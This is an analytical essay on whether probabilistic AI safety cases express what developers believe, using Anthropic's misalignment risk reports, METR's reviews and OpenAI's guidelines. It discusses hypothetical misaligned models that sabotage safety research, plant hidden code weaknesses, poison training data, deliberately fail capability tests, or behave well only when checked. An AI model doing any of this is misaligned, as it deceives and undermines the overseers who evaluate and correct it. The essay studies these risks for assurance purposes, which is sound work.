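# Can probabilistic safety cases express what AI developers believe?

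## What is a probabilistic safety case, and what would it mean for one to express a belief?

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers, who also call it an assurance case, write one for a nuclear plant, an aircraft or a railway, where a failure can kill many people and the people who must approve the system did not build it. The practice formally began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Since 2024, a growing number of researchers have tried to apply it to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and Anthropic now publishes periodic risk reports containing similar arguments. A probabilistic safety case attaches probabilities to the argument or its conclusion.

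If a developer publishes a safety case that puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, the figure may be the developer's opinion, or it may only follow from a simplified model of how things go wrong, which the people who built it do not fully trust. Most readers will take it as the developer's opinion.

### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), one of the field's early proposals, lists four components of a safety case. The objectives define "safe enough", the arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope sets the conditions under which all of this holds. The developer has to explain why its test results and practices leave the risk acceptably low, since neither test results nor a record of good practice amounts to a safety case by itself. The system counts as unsafe until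 the developer has explained this convincingly.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a worked template for one danger, that an AI model helps people carry out cyberattacks. Its conclusion, called the top claim, is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Nobody can test that directly, so the template splits it into the sub-claims that the system would not make attackers better at conventional attacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

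For conventional attacks, the developer picks concrete scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one, a technical non-expert uses the system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Goemans and colleagues call such a scenario a risk model, meaning a description of how the AI model under assessment could do harm. The developer then turns the scenario into tasks and measures how well the AI model does on them. These tasks can include "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable computer system. The lowest-level claims in the argument, called leaves, rest directly on evidence or on somebody's judgement. An example is "the system did not beat the apprentice-level baseline on this set of tasks".

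Each step up from the leaves needs an assumption. The system's failure in the exercises shows that it cannot help a real attacker only if the exercises resemble real attacks. Safety engineers write that condition down as a side-claim so that others can dispute it. A defeater is a specific doubt that, if it holds, breaks a step. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) extends the cyber template with an invented example. A developer cannot test for attacks that it cannot foresee, so it claims that it would detect a new type of attack and take the AI system offline within seven days. As evidence, it offers a successful test of its shutdown protocol. The defeater is that managers under pressure to keep the system running may not follow the protocol, even if it worked perfectly in the test.

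The developer's staff write the case. A reviewer, who may be an internal team, an outside auditor or a regulator, examines it, and then a board or a regulator decides. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that reviewers do not redo the developer's work, though they may commission their own analyses and write a "sentencing statement" with their verdict. In Barrett and colleagues' model statement, the assessor writes "I judge" that the system satisfies the claim, and adds that they understand the system and have actively explored doubts. So the reviewer, rather than the developer, states a belief in the first person, and the statement contains no number.

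### Where a probability can appear

Early proposals for AI safety cases differed over how much to use numbers. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a rationale for thinking that the chance of an AI system causing a catastrophe during a set period of deployment is below a threshold such as 0.1%. It sorts the possible arguments into four families: the system cannot cause a catastrophe (inability), the measures around it would prevent one (control), it could cause one but reliably behaves well (trustworthiness), or credible AI advisers vouch for it (deference). Developers have the option of putting a probability on every box in the diagram of the argument and combining them into one estimate.

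Buhl and colleagues illustrated an objective with a far stricter figure, a yearly chance below 1 in 10 million of an event that kills at least 1,000 people, but they expected early cases to use words instead of numbers. Goemans and colleagues chose not to use a number. They wrote that tying test scores to a numerical threshold would suggest "a level of calculability and rigour that is currently not within ...", and they thought a qualitative threshold was more honest, even though it leaves room for interpretation. Their objection is already about belief, since it implies that a developer should not publish a more precise estimate than it has.

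When a number does appear, it can be any of three quite different things.

The probability in a safety case can be part of its claim. "The chance of serious harm is below 1 in 10,000" is a statement about the system and its surroundings, and somebody can believe it firmly, weakly or not at all.

The probability in a safety case can be a degree of confidence in a claim. For example, "We are 95% sure that deployment poses no unacceptable risk" attaches a number to a claim that doesn't itself contain one.

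The probability can also be the output of a risk model. An analyst lists the ways harm could occur, estimates how likely each step is, then multiplies and adds these probabilities to get an overall figure. That figure is the result of a calculation, and it may or may not be what anyone believes.

A single sentence can contain two of these. Bloomfield and Rushby's manifesto *Assurance 2.0* (2020) gives the example of "95% confidence that the reliability is better than three nines". Three nines means that the system works 99.9% of the time, and the 95% is how sure somebody is that it works more often than that.

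Barrett and colleagues explain the difference with a weather forecast. Suppose a forecaster predicts sun all day tomorrow, and forecasts like this have been wrong one time in 20. If the past record is a fair guide to the future, she can add that she is 95% confident in the forecast. That figure describes how reliable her method and reasons are, and it is separate from the forecast, even if the forecast is itself a probability. Forecasters can check years of past forecasts, but no one has a comparable record of frontier AI safety cases that held up or failed, so the 95% in an AI case will mostly come from judgement.

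They also set out a trade-off. A developer can make a strong claim, that the system poses no cyber risk whatever, and accept low confidence in it. Or it can make a weaker one, that the probability of damage above some number of dollars or deaths is at most so many per cent, and hope for higher confidence. The belief that the deployed system will be safe depends on both quantities, which they write as

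P(deployed system is safe) = f(P(safe according to the claim), P(confidence in the argument)),

without saying what the function f is. It would be hard to say, because an ingredient is missing. Somebody who is 95% sure that the chance of harm is below 1 in 10,000 has said nothing about the other 5%. The chance there might be 1 in 9,000 or it might be one half, and the overall danger depends heavily on which.

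Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, make the same distinction by where the probability appears. In an internal assessment, the probability is an explicit part of the top claim. For some nuclear systems, for example, the top claim gives a probability that the system fails when called upon, and probabilities for the sub-claims and evidence justify that figure. In an external assessment, the top claim states no probability ("the system is correct"), and people attach their degree of belief to it. Assurance 2.0, their framework for building and judging safety cases, includes rules for calculating that degree of belief from the leaves of the argument upwards. They suggest that the two could be combined, so that the argument itself covers randomness in the world (how many sensors fail on a mission) and the external assessment covers doubt about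 the evidence.

When someone needs an explicit figure for the system's failure rate, Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to have it argued within the safety case. Barrett and colleagues give one reason to do this, which is that an outside assessment applies the same generic method to every argument, while a number in the top claim pushes the developer to justify that number for that system. However, an internal figure tells a reader less about what anyone believes. Bloomfield and Rushby define confidence in a claim as a subjective estimate that the claim is true, so an external figure is a belief by definition. Since an internal figure is another claim in the case, a reader still has to ask how strongly its writers believe it.

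### Degrees of belief

A degree of belief, written as a probability, is usually called a credence. In the 1920s the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring it by what a person is prepared to do, and the mathematician de Finetti (1937), in *La prévision*, developed a similar idea. In the betting version, as Rabinowicz and Eriksson summarise it, a bet costs C and pays S if some proposition is true. If a person would as willingly buy the bet as sell it, their credence in the proposition is C divided by S. For example, an engineer who would as willingly buy as sell, for $5, a ticket that pays $1,000 if a certain AI system causes a catastrophe has a credence of 1 in 200 that it will. Bets on catastrophe are a poor measure, because the winner may be unable to use the money. Ramsey's broader idea, that the strength of a belief is roughly how far someone would act on it, works better here. We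 can also look at whether the engineer would delay the release, or give up a month's revenue for another round of tests.

Aviation safety figures also depend partly on what engineers believe. The requirement for airliners is no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. As Bloomfield and Rushby explain, a system that has run for some number of hours without failing has, if one knows nothing else about it, only about an even chance of running for as long again. Testing alone would therefore take around 115,000 years to establish the airliner figure. Certification works because the engineers begin with a belief that the software contains few or no critical faults, which they have to justify by how they designed and checked it. If they are 95% confident of this, then after failure-free testing they can expect about ten times as many hours again without a critical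 failure.

### What the risk model gives and what people think

Suppose a statistical model of an election gives the incumbent a probability of winning above 999,999,999 in a billion, and a person has no other information. The essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* uses this example to argue that the person should be much less confident of a win than the model's output implies. That seems right, because the chance that the modellers made a mistake somewhere in the polling data, the assumptions or the code is far greater than one in a billion.

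The billion-to-one figure is a model-conditional probability, which is the probability of an outcome if the model is right. The person's overall credence is the probability they assign to the outcome after allowing for the model being wrong. In a safety case, the outcome is harm and the model is the risk model.

Suppose an AI developer is about to release a new AI model, and its risk model contains one route to catastrophe. In the risk model, the chance that a capable group tries to use the AI model for a mass-casualty attack in the coming year is 1 in 10. If a group tries, the chance that it gets past the safeguards is 1 in 50, and if it gets past them, the chance that the attack succeeds before anyone stops it is 1 in 20. The developer multiplies these to get 1 in 10,000 and puts that figure in its safety case. When a friend privately asks the engineers who built the risk model how likely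 the release is to lead to a catastrophe within the year, they say about 1 in 200.

On these facts, no one has to be lying. The multiplication is correct, but the engineers may suspect that real attackers will try harder than the testers did, or that there are routes to disaster nobody wrote down, and the calculation accounts for neither possibility. The engineers' figure isn't necessarily better. It could be too pessimistic, and it gives reviewers almost nothing to check, whereas they can dispute every factor in the risk model.

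That is a real argument for publishing the model's figure. A forum essay, *in defence of epistemic modesty*, makes a similar argument about individuals. Someone might put a claim at 0.8 on their own judgement and at 0.6 after allowing for what their peers think. The 0.8 is usually more useful to share, because others can combine it with their own estimates. But the essay asks people to say which of the two they are giving, and reports that they rarely do. The imaginary developer's honesty also depends on saying which figure it is giving. It can truthfully say "our risk model gives 1 in 10,000", but if the engineers speak for the company, "we believe the risk is 1 in 10,000" is false. The published sentence is most likely to be "the risk is 1 in 10,000", which many readers will take as the company's belief.

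The difference can decide whether the system ships. Clymer and colleagues give an example threshold of 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. The published figure is a tenth of that, so it would meet the threshold, but the engineers' figure is five times too high.

A probabilistic safety case expresses a belief if the probability it states is a credence that some person or group holds, so we first need to know whose it is. It also matters whether the probability includes doubt about the risk model, since one that leaves this out is at most a belief about what would follow if the model were right. A third test is whether the developer would use the probability for its own decisions, such as when to delay a release or how much to spend on emergency plans. A probability can meet one of these conditions and not another. A board that has only ever seen a figure of 1 in 10,000 may sincerely believe it without having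 considered whether the risk model is any good. A company may cite the same figure to justify a release while it prepares for accidents as if the risk were 1 in 200, and its spending is then better evidence of what it believes than its safety case.

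## What do AI developers' published risk arguments say?

AI developers that publish arguments about catastrophic risk have mostly rated that risk in words, such as "low" or "very unlikely". The main example is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which assesses the Claude models the company had by 15 July 2026. These include Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model, known only as Model 2, that the company keeps for its own staff. The 186-page report covers the danger from misaligned AI models, from AI that automates AI research, and from help with chemical and biological weapons. Its argument about misalignment is the most formal and looks the most like a probabilistic safety case.

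### How Anthropic divides the risk

Anthropic calls a computation inside an AI model misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would object to it, for example because they found it unethical, illegal or contrary to the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. Honest mistakes do not count. Anthropic worries that an AI model with wide access to an organisation's systems could tamper with those systems or with the organisation's decisions, and so make a later disaster more likely. For instance, the model might falsify the results of safety research.

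Anthropic defines risk here as the expected total of catastrophic harm from misaligned computations, after subtracting whatever harm people prevent. An expected total is an average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths is an expected 1,000 deaths. "Low risk" therefore describes an amount of harm, which could come from a tiny chance of something enormous or a larger chance of something less bad. Readers easily mistake it for a probability. In SiliconANGLE's news story about the report, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the reporter wrote that Anthropic had earlier estimated a "very low" chance of such tampering.

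The argument begins with a list of eight pathways by which a misaligned AI model could contribute to a catastrophe. They include deliberately doing poor safety research, leaving hidden weaknesses in code and corrupting the data that will train later AI models. Anthropic sets aside the risk from any other pathway, which it considers low because it thinks its list is good enough (Claim 7). It also sets aside the risk from misalignment that somebody planted on purpose, which it also argues is low (Claim 8).

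Anthropic calls the rest covered risk and divides it by the kind of misalignment behind it. Known misalignment is the kind that Anthropic has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment can be pervasive, affecting behaviour across so many inputs that it should show up in training or tests. Or it can be context-dependent, appearing only in circumstances narrow enough for tests to miss. Covered risk is then a sum,

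R(covered) = R(known) + R(unknown pervasive) + R(unknown context-dependent),

and each term in the sum is a product:

R = P(this misalignment occurs) × (expected harm if it occurs) × (share of that harm that nobody prevents).

Anthropic argues that enough of these factors are small, and attaches these words to them:

| Kind of misalignment | Does it occur? | Harm if it occurs | Will somebody prevent the harm? |
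|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, Anthropic has seen it | Low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Claim 4 covers this and the next column together | Low, with less confidence than Claim 3 | Likely (Claim 5) |

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that the formula is an accounting identity. Any misalignment must be known or unknown, and pervasive or not, so the formula is as correct for a disastrous AI model as for a safe one, and all the evidence is in the ratings.

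Anthropic's reassurance about unknown pervasive misalignment rests almost entirely on its judgment that such misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic does not rate the harm, and claims only that somebody is "somewhat likely" to prevent it. Mowshowitz disputes even the "somewhat likely" claim, because this kind of misalignment would already have passed every check undetected, and a company that had missed it would probably not stop the damage.

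The formula also requires the share of harm that gets through, but the claims in the last column give the likelihood of stopping an attempt. If uncaught attempts tend to be the most skilful, stopping 80% of attempts could leave much more than 20% of the harm.

### How much depends on Claim 1

Claim 1, that the AI models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, does not appear in the formula, but many of the ratings depend on it. Anthropic uses "covert capabilities" to mean the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight it uses to evaluate and restrain its models. A model with them could plan something without leaving a trace in its written reasoning, or behave well only when somebody was checking. Anthropic's evidence for Claim 1 is that its models do badly on tests of these skills.

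Anthropic has not observed severe pervasive misalignment in its AI models. This is good evidence that the models have none, provided they could not have hidden it. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims fail if Claim 1 is false.

An AI model that was good at hiding things might hide that ability by failing the tests on purpose. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its argument, along with the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than it believes. Mowshowitz still thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now, but he expects it to become less true over time.

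We can put rough numbers on how much Claim 1 matters. Anthropic supports the "very unlikely" of Claim 3 with four weaker sub-claims. Its experience with earlier AI models makes unknown severe pervasive misalignment "unlikely", and so do its alignment tests on the current ones. Its experiments in training AI models to misbehave make it "somewhat unlikely", and so does what it knows about how it trained these ones. Suppose that somebody starts at even odds. Each piece of evidence on its own would bring them down to 25% where Anthropic writes "unlikely", and to 40% where it writes "somewhat unlikely". If the four pieces are independent, the odds multiply:

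1/3 × 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/81,

which is a probability of just under 5%. "Very unlikely" seems a fair description of that.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that Claim 1 is false, and that in this case none of the evidence counts, so the person is back at even odds. The probability becomes 0.9 × 4.7% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 9%. A modest doubt about one claim has nearly doubled the figure and accounts for more than half of the new one. Even odds is a pessimistic starting point, and some of the evidence about training would still count if Claim 1 were false, but four reasons that can all fail together provide much weaker support than four independent ones.

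### Putting numbers on the words

Anthropic states all eight claims without figures. To compare them with a threshold such as the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues suggest, a reader has to convert their wording into probabilities, and people differ a great deal over what probability words mean.

In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's office of estimates in the 1950s, described the classic case of people agreeing on a phrase without realising how much they disagreed about the probability. In 1951 his office wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what the phrase meant, Kent said he put the chance of an attack at about 65%. This startled the official, who had assumed a much lower figure. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence with him, and their estimates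 ranged from 20% to 80%.

A rating such as "low" could also hide disagreement. If ten people at a company sign off on it, we know that each was willing to accept the word, but we know very little about what each believes.

Some organisations deal with this by publishing a scale. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has one. So do the US intelligence agencies, in a 2015 directive on analytic standards. The two scales do not agree:

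| Phrase | IPCC | US intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |

Publishing a scale for probability phrases does not ensure that readers interpret them as intended. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por showed people sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities the sentences conveyed. The answers varied widely and were closer to 50% than the panel intended, even when people had the IPCC's scale in front of them. *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (2014), by Budescu and colleagues, found much the same in 24 countries. Putting the numerical range next to the phrase in the sentence brought people's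 readings closer to the official meaning.

Anthropic may have had neither scale in mind, but both are reasonable for estimating the probability that the unknown pervasive misalignment described in Claims 3 and 6 occurs and that nobody prevents the harm. Neither scale includes "somewhat likely", so we generously read it as "likely". On the IPCC's scale, the misalignment has a probability of at most 10%, and the chance that nobody prevents the harm is at most 34%, so the combined probability is between zero and 3.4%. On the intelligence agencies' scale, it is between 1% and 9%. Multiplying the midpoints of the individual ranges gives about 0.9% on the IPCC's scale and about 4% on the agencies'.

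So the answer changes almost fivefold with the choice of scale, and the ranges are wider still. These figures leave out the factor for harm, which might be small, so they aren't probabilities of catastrophe. But a reader can't tell from the words whether a risk is under 0.1%, because "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale covers both 1 in 11 and 1 in a million.

The words are also a problem when an argument has several steps that are each only "likely". For most harm that could arise from its internal use of AI models, Anthropic supports the "likely" in Claim 5 with four steps. A misaligned AI model would have to make several attempts, some of these would happen where the company monitors, the monitoring would catch at least one, and staff would then prevent the harm. If each step has a probability of 66%, all four hold only 19% of the time. Even at 80%, the top of the agencies' range for "likely",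 all four hold only 41% of the time. For the conclusion to count as "likely", each step must be "very likely", with a probability of about 90% on the IPCC's scale or 86% on the agencies'.

Neither scale was made for catastrophes. The IPCC's lowest band, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from zero to 1%, and the agencies' lowest band runs from 1% to 5%. Safety researchers have proposed thresholds from 0.1% down to 1 in 10 million a year, all of which fall within the IPCC's lowest band and below the agencies' lowest band.

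Goemans and colleagues' argument for using words still has some merit, because a developer that wrote "0.3%" with no idea whether it should be 3% would mislead its readers. But a developer could write "between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000", which would be honest about the uncertainty and still exclude values outside that range.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has rated sabotage risk from its AI models several times. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible" for the models the company had deployed by that summer. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". Its rating was "very low, but higher than for previous models" in April and became "low" in August.

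The April wording shows how coarse the ratings are. Anthropic thought that the risk had gone up, and kept the same two words.

Anthropic has also changed what its ratings measure. The February assessment of Opus 4.6 included harm from "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations". By April Anthropic had excluded honest mistakes, and it excluded them again in August. The argument also changed form. In the pilot, Anthropic (2025) went through the pathways to harm and assessed how much reassurance came from the AI model's abilities, its goals and the company's power to detect trouble. It found strong reassurance against harm that would take long, reliable and undetected effort, and less against one-off actions. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) called the threat "sabotage" and argued mainly from prior expectations and the company's alignment tests. By August the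 company called the threat "misalignment in high-stakes settings" and used the formula for expected harm.

The "very low" rating in the February assessment of Opus 4.6 and the "low" rating in the August report measure different risks, because the August report covers newer AI models and a narrower range of causes. Leaving out honest mistakes should have made the risk smaller, so the risk from the remaining causes may have increased more than the change in wording suggests.

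SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic attributed the change in its risk rating to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its AI models, which would mean the rating changed because of new evidence. In the risk argument itself, as Mowshowitz quotes it, Anthropic instead cites increased uncertainty. It says its claims imply that covered risk is very low, but "in an abundance of caution we assess risk to be only low". It adds that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

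So the incidents do not seem to have changed the claims enough to change the result. Anthropic raised the overall rating because the incidents made it less sure that the argument was sound.

If the rating expresses a credence, Anthropic's belief changed, just as the imaginary engineers' estimate rose when they doubted their risk model. "Very low" would then describe the risk if the argument is right, and "low" would be Anthropic's view after allowing for the argument being wrong. The company would have published both and explained the difference, which is much better than publishing only the first.

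However, the rating could also be a safety margin. An engineer who expects a bridge to carry 10 tonnes and designs it for 30 does not believe the load will be 30. If "low" is such a margin, Anthropic still believes the risk is "very low" but is choosing to act as if it were higher. Anthropic cites both "abundance of caution", which sounds like a margin, and "increased uncertainty", which sounds like a belief, in the same sentence.

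Mowshowitz noticed that the overall rating could not have been "very low" anyway. Total risk includes the risk from deliberately planted misalignment, which is "low" according to Claim 8, and the total cannot be lower than any of its parts. If that is right, Anthropic's caution made no difference, at least to the overall rating.

### Agreeing with the rating and not the argument

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. When it reviewed the pilot report, METR (2025) read unredacted drafts, asked for more non-public evidence and agreed that the risk was very low. Both the report and METR's response went through several revisions during the review, so the published argument already reflected some of METR's criticism.

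METR was less satisfied with the February Risk Report's section on automated research. Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. It relied partly on a survey about how people at the company used the model. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but agreed because of evidence from after the release. Its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do such research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it could.

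Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August misalignment argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the AI models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

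METR and Anthropic therefore both conclude that the risk is low, but for different reasons. In the terms that Clymer and colleagues use, much of Anthropic's case is about trustworthiness (severe misalignment is unlikely) and control (staff would probably prevent the harm), while METR's reason is closer to inability. This difference hardly affects the rating for July's AI models, but it matters a lot for the next ones. If the risk is low because the AI models behave well and people would catch the exceptions, a more capable AI model may be just as safe, as long as its training and oversight are as good. If the risk is low because current AI models cannot do enough damage, every gain in capability raises it.

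Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that the methods behind the report would detect a higher risk. This is a serious criticism, because a result of "low" is weak evidence against moderate risk if the method would probably give the same result when the risk was moderate.

Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is roughly a doubling of the pace of progress compared with the time before AI was helping. In August Anthropic judged that it had not reached the threshold, though it said it was less confident of this. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with another of the August ratings, that the catastrophic risk from July's AI models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. People can estimate a rate of progress from records,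 so the threshold gave METR and Anthropic something definite to disagree about, which the word "low" did not.

### Evidence that the public cannot see

Reviewers usually see more than the public does. METR (2026) looked at two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, one from February and a revised one from March. The version Anthropic shared with METR included five passages that Anthropic removed from the public one (METR, 2026).

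METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was much more heavily redacted. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, because publishing ways to speed up AI progress as evidence of its danger would add to the danger. But readers cannot examine the main evidence for METR's conclusions.

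Redaction can make an argument look better or worse than it is. In October, examples withheld from the public report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In November, redaction seems to have made the argument look weaker than it was. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) takes METR to imply that its full case for a speed-up is stronger than the part it is allowed to publish. METR is more guarded, and writes that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

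Anthropic bases its beliefs on everything it knows, but a public argument can justify those beliefs only with public evidence. For the rest, outsiders have to trust the company and a reviewer who has seen more. How much they should trust the reviewer depends partly on whether the reviewer was free to disagree. For the October review, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the text. It redacted nothing, and METR did not change any of its conclusions. For the November reviews, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose any redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted information. The November arrangement is better for readers because they at least learn where information is missing.

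### OpenAI's guidelines

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which an AI model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. But OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new and complex behaviour.

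These are guidelines for making an argument about risk. They describe how OpenAI intends to decide whether to continue a training run, but not how dangerous it thinks its AI models are. Anthropic has exposed itself to more criticism by publishing an argument and a rating. METR could criticize Anthropic's survey and monitoring only because Anthropic had published an argument to examine.

On the other hand, OpenAI's procedure has a feature that would help with Kent's problem. After the training team writes its safety case, someone outside the team looks for holes in the argument, independently assesses the risk, and writes a dissent report. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language news article about the guidelines.

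The dissent report records a second opinion alongside the first, so the company does not have to reduce an internal disagreement to one agreed word. When each leader has a veto, a run goes ahead only if even the most worried leader is willing to allow it, assuming that they all feel free to say no, whereas a majority could approve a run that some leaders thought reckless. The guidelines give internal overseers and auditors access to the safety cases, and they promise the public the findings of investigations into serious misalignment incidents. If OpenAI also published the safety cases with their dissent reports, outsiders could see how much two informed people at the same company disagreed.

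## Whose belief is a developer's belief?

In April 2026, Anthropic wrote of its AI model Claude Mythos Preview, "We do not believe it has dangerous coherent goals" that would make sabotage more likely. Thousands of people work at Anthropic and they don't all agree about AI risk, so it isn't obvious who "we" refers to.

"We" could mean the authors. Bowman and three colleagues put their names to the 2025 pilot report, so a reader can at least ask them what they think. But the people who write a safety case may not be trying to state their own view. Barrett and colleagues compare them to a defence lawyer, who makes the strongest argument she can for her client, and recommend that other people argue against the safety case so that the two sides' biases roughly cancel. Under that arrangement, a low risk figure is part of the defence and need not be what the writers believe. Bowman and colleagues,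 by contrast, called their document a risk report because they were describing the risk they thought there was, not arguing that it was below a level set in advance.

"We" could also be the executives who approve the document. They decide whether to release the system, so their beliefs have the largest effect on everyone else. But they will usually have read much less of the evidence than the authors, and may just be trusting the team. The two groups can also disagree widely, as when NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle at around 1 in 100 and its managers put it at around 1 in 100,000.

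"We" could also mean the staff as a whole, in which case the company's belief is some kind of average of their beliefs. Finally, the company's belief could be a position it adopts through a procedure, as a court adopts a ruling, without any individual needing to hold it.

### Can a company believe anything?

In *On Social Facts* (1989), the philosopher Margaret Gilbert argues that a group believes something when its members have jointly committed themselves to believing it as a body. Each member has openly shown willingness to go along, and nobody can withdraw from the commitment alone. She rejects the simplest account, that a group believes something if most of its members do. Suppose a reading group discusses a poem and settles on an interpretation. A member who later contradicts it without warning can expect a rebuke, even if several members never privately agreed with it. Gilbert's account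 fits companies quite well, and it explains why employees who publicly disagree with their employer usually add that they speak only for themselves.

K. Brad Wray and other critics reply that Gilbert has described acceptance, which people can choose for practical reasons, whereas belief has to respond to evidence. Jennifer Lackey, in *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021), gives the example of a tobacco company whose directors all know that smoking is dangerous but jointly commit to the position that it is safe. On Gilbert's account the company believes smoking is safe, so it isn't lying when it tells its customers so, which can't be right. For a group to believe a claim, Lackey requires that a significant share of the members with authority over the matter believe it themselves, and that their reasons are consistent with one another.

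Lackey's account is the most useful of these for readers of a risk report, because they can use it to distinguish a sincere report from a convenient one. Her condition about reasons also matters, since people can agree on the word "low" for quite different reasons, as METR and Anthropic did over the August report.

Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), are more willing to accept that an organisation's beliefs can differ from its members'. They think an organisation can have beliefs of its own if it forms judgements in an orderly way, keeps them consistent and acts on them. Voting on each claim separately does not reliably keep judgements consistent. This problem is called the discursive dilemma, and the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager first noticed it in courts with several judges.

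Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have to decide whether an AI model is safe to release. They agree that it is safe only if its safeguards prevent misuse and it behaves well of its own accord.

| | Safeguards stop misuse | AI model behaves well | Release is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the three members is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from the two together. If the committee votes on the premises and derives the conclusion from them, it will announce that the release is safe, although two of its three members think it isn't. If it votes on the conclusion, it will refuse the release, but no reason for refusing will have majority support.

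List and Pettit proved in 2002 that this is a general problem. No voting procedure can handle every combination of consistent opinions, always produce complete and consistent group judgements, count all members equally and also decide every claim by the same rule. Organisations usually give up the last condition and let either the premises or the conclusion take priority. People build a safety case from the leaves upwards, which favours the premises. A company can therefore follow a careful procedure and publish a top claim that most of its experts reject.

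### Two experts who both say 9%

When a safety case uses probabilities, its published conclusion can differ from what every expert believes, even if the experts agree exactly. Suppose an attacker can use an AI model to cause a catastrophe only by getting past the safeguards and then carrying out the attack, and that success at each step is independent. One expert thinks the safeguards are weak and the attack is hard, so she gives the attacker a 90% chance at the first step and a 10% chance at the second. Another thinks the safeguards are strong and the attack is easy, so he gives 10% and 90%. Both therefore put the chance of catastrophe at 9%. If the developer averages their figures for each step before multiplying, it gets 50% for each step and publishes 25%.

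The developer wants one probability for each leaf, so it averages the experts' figures. The average of 90% and 10% is 50% for each condition, and multiplying the two averages gives 25%. The safety case then reports a risk nearly three times as high as either expert believes. Here the error exaggerates the danger, but the same arithmetic would have exaggerated the safety if the claim had been that the system is safe.

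Now imagine a different panel, with one expert who gives both conditions 90% and another who gives both 10%. Their conclusions are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. The leaf averages are again 50% and 50%, and the safety case again reports 25%. Averaging at the leaves throws away the information about which figures belong to the same person. Written out, the relation is

average of the products = product of the averages + covariance,

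where the covariance measures whether experts who give one condition a high probability also tend to give the other a high one. It is −16 percentage points for the first panel (25 − 16 = 9) and +16 for the second (25 + 16 = 41).

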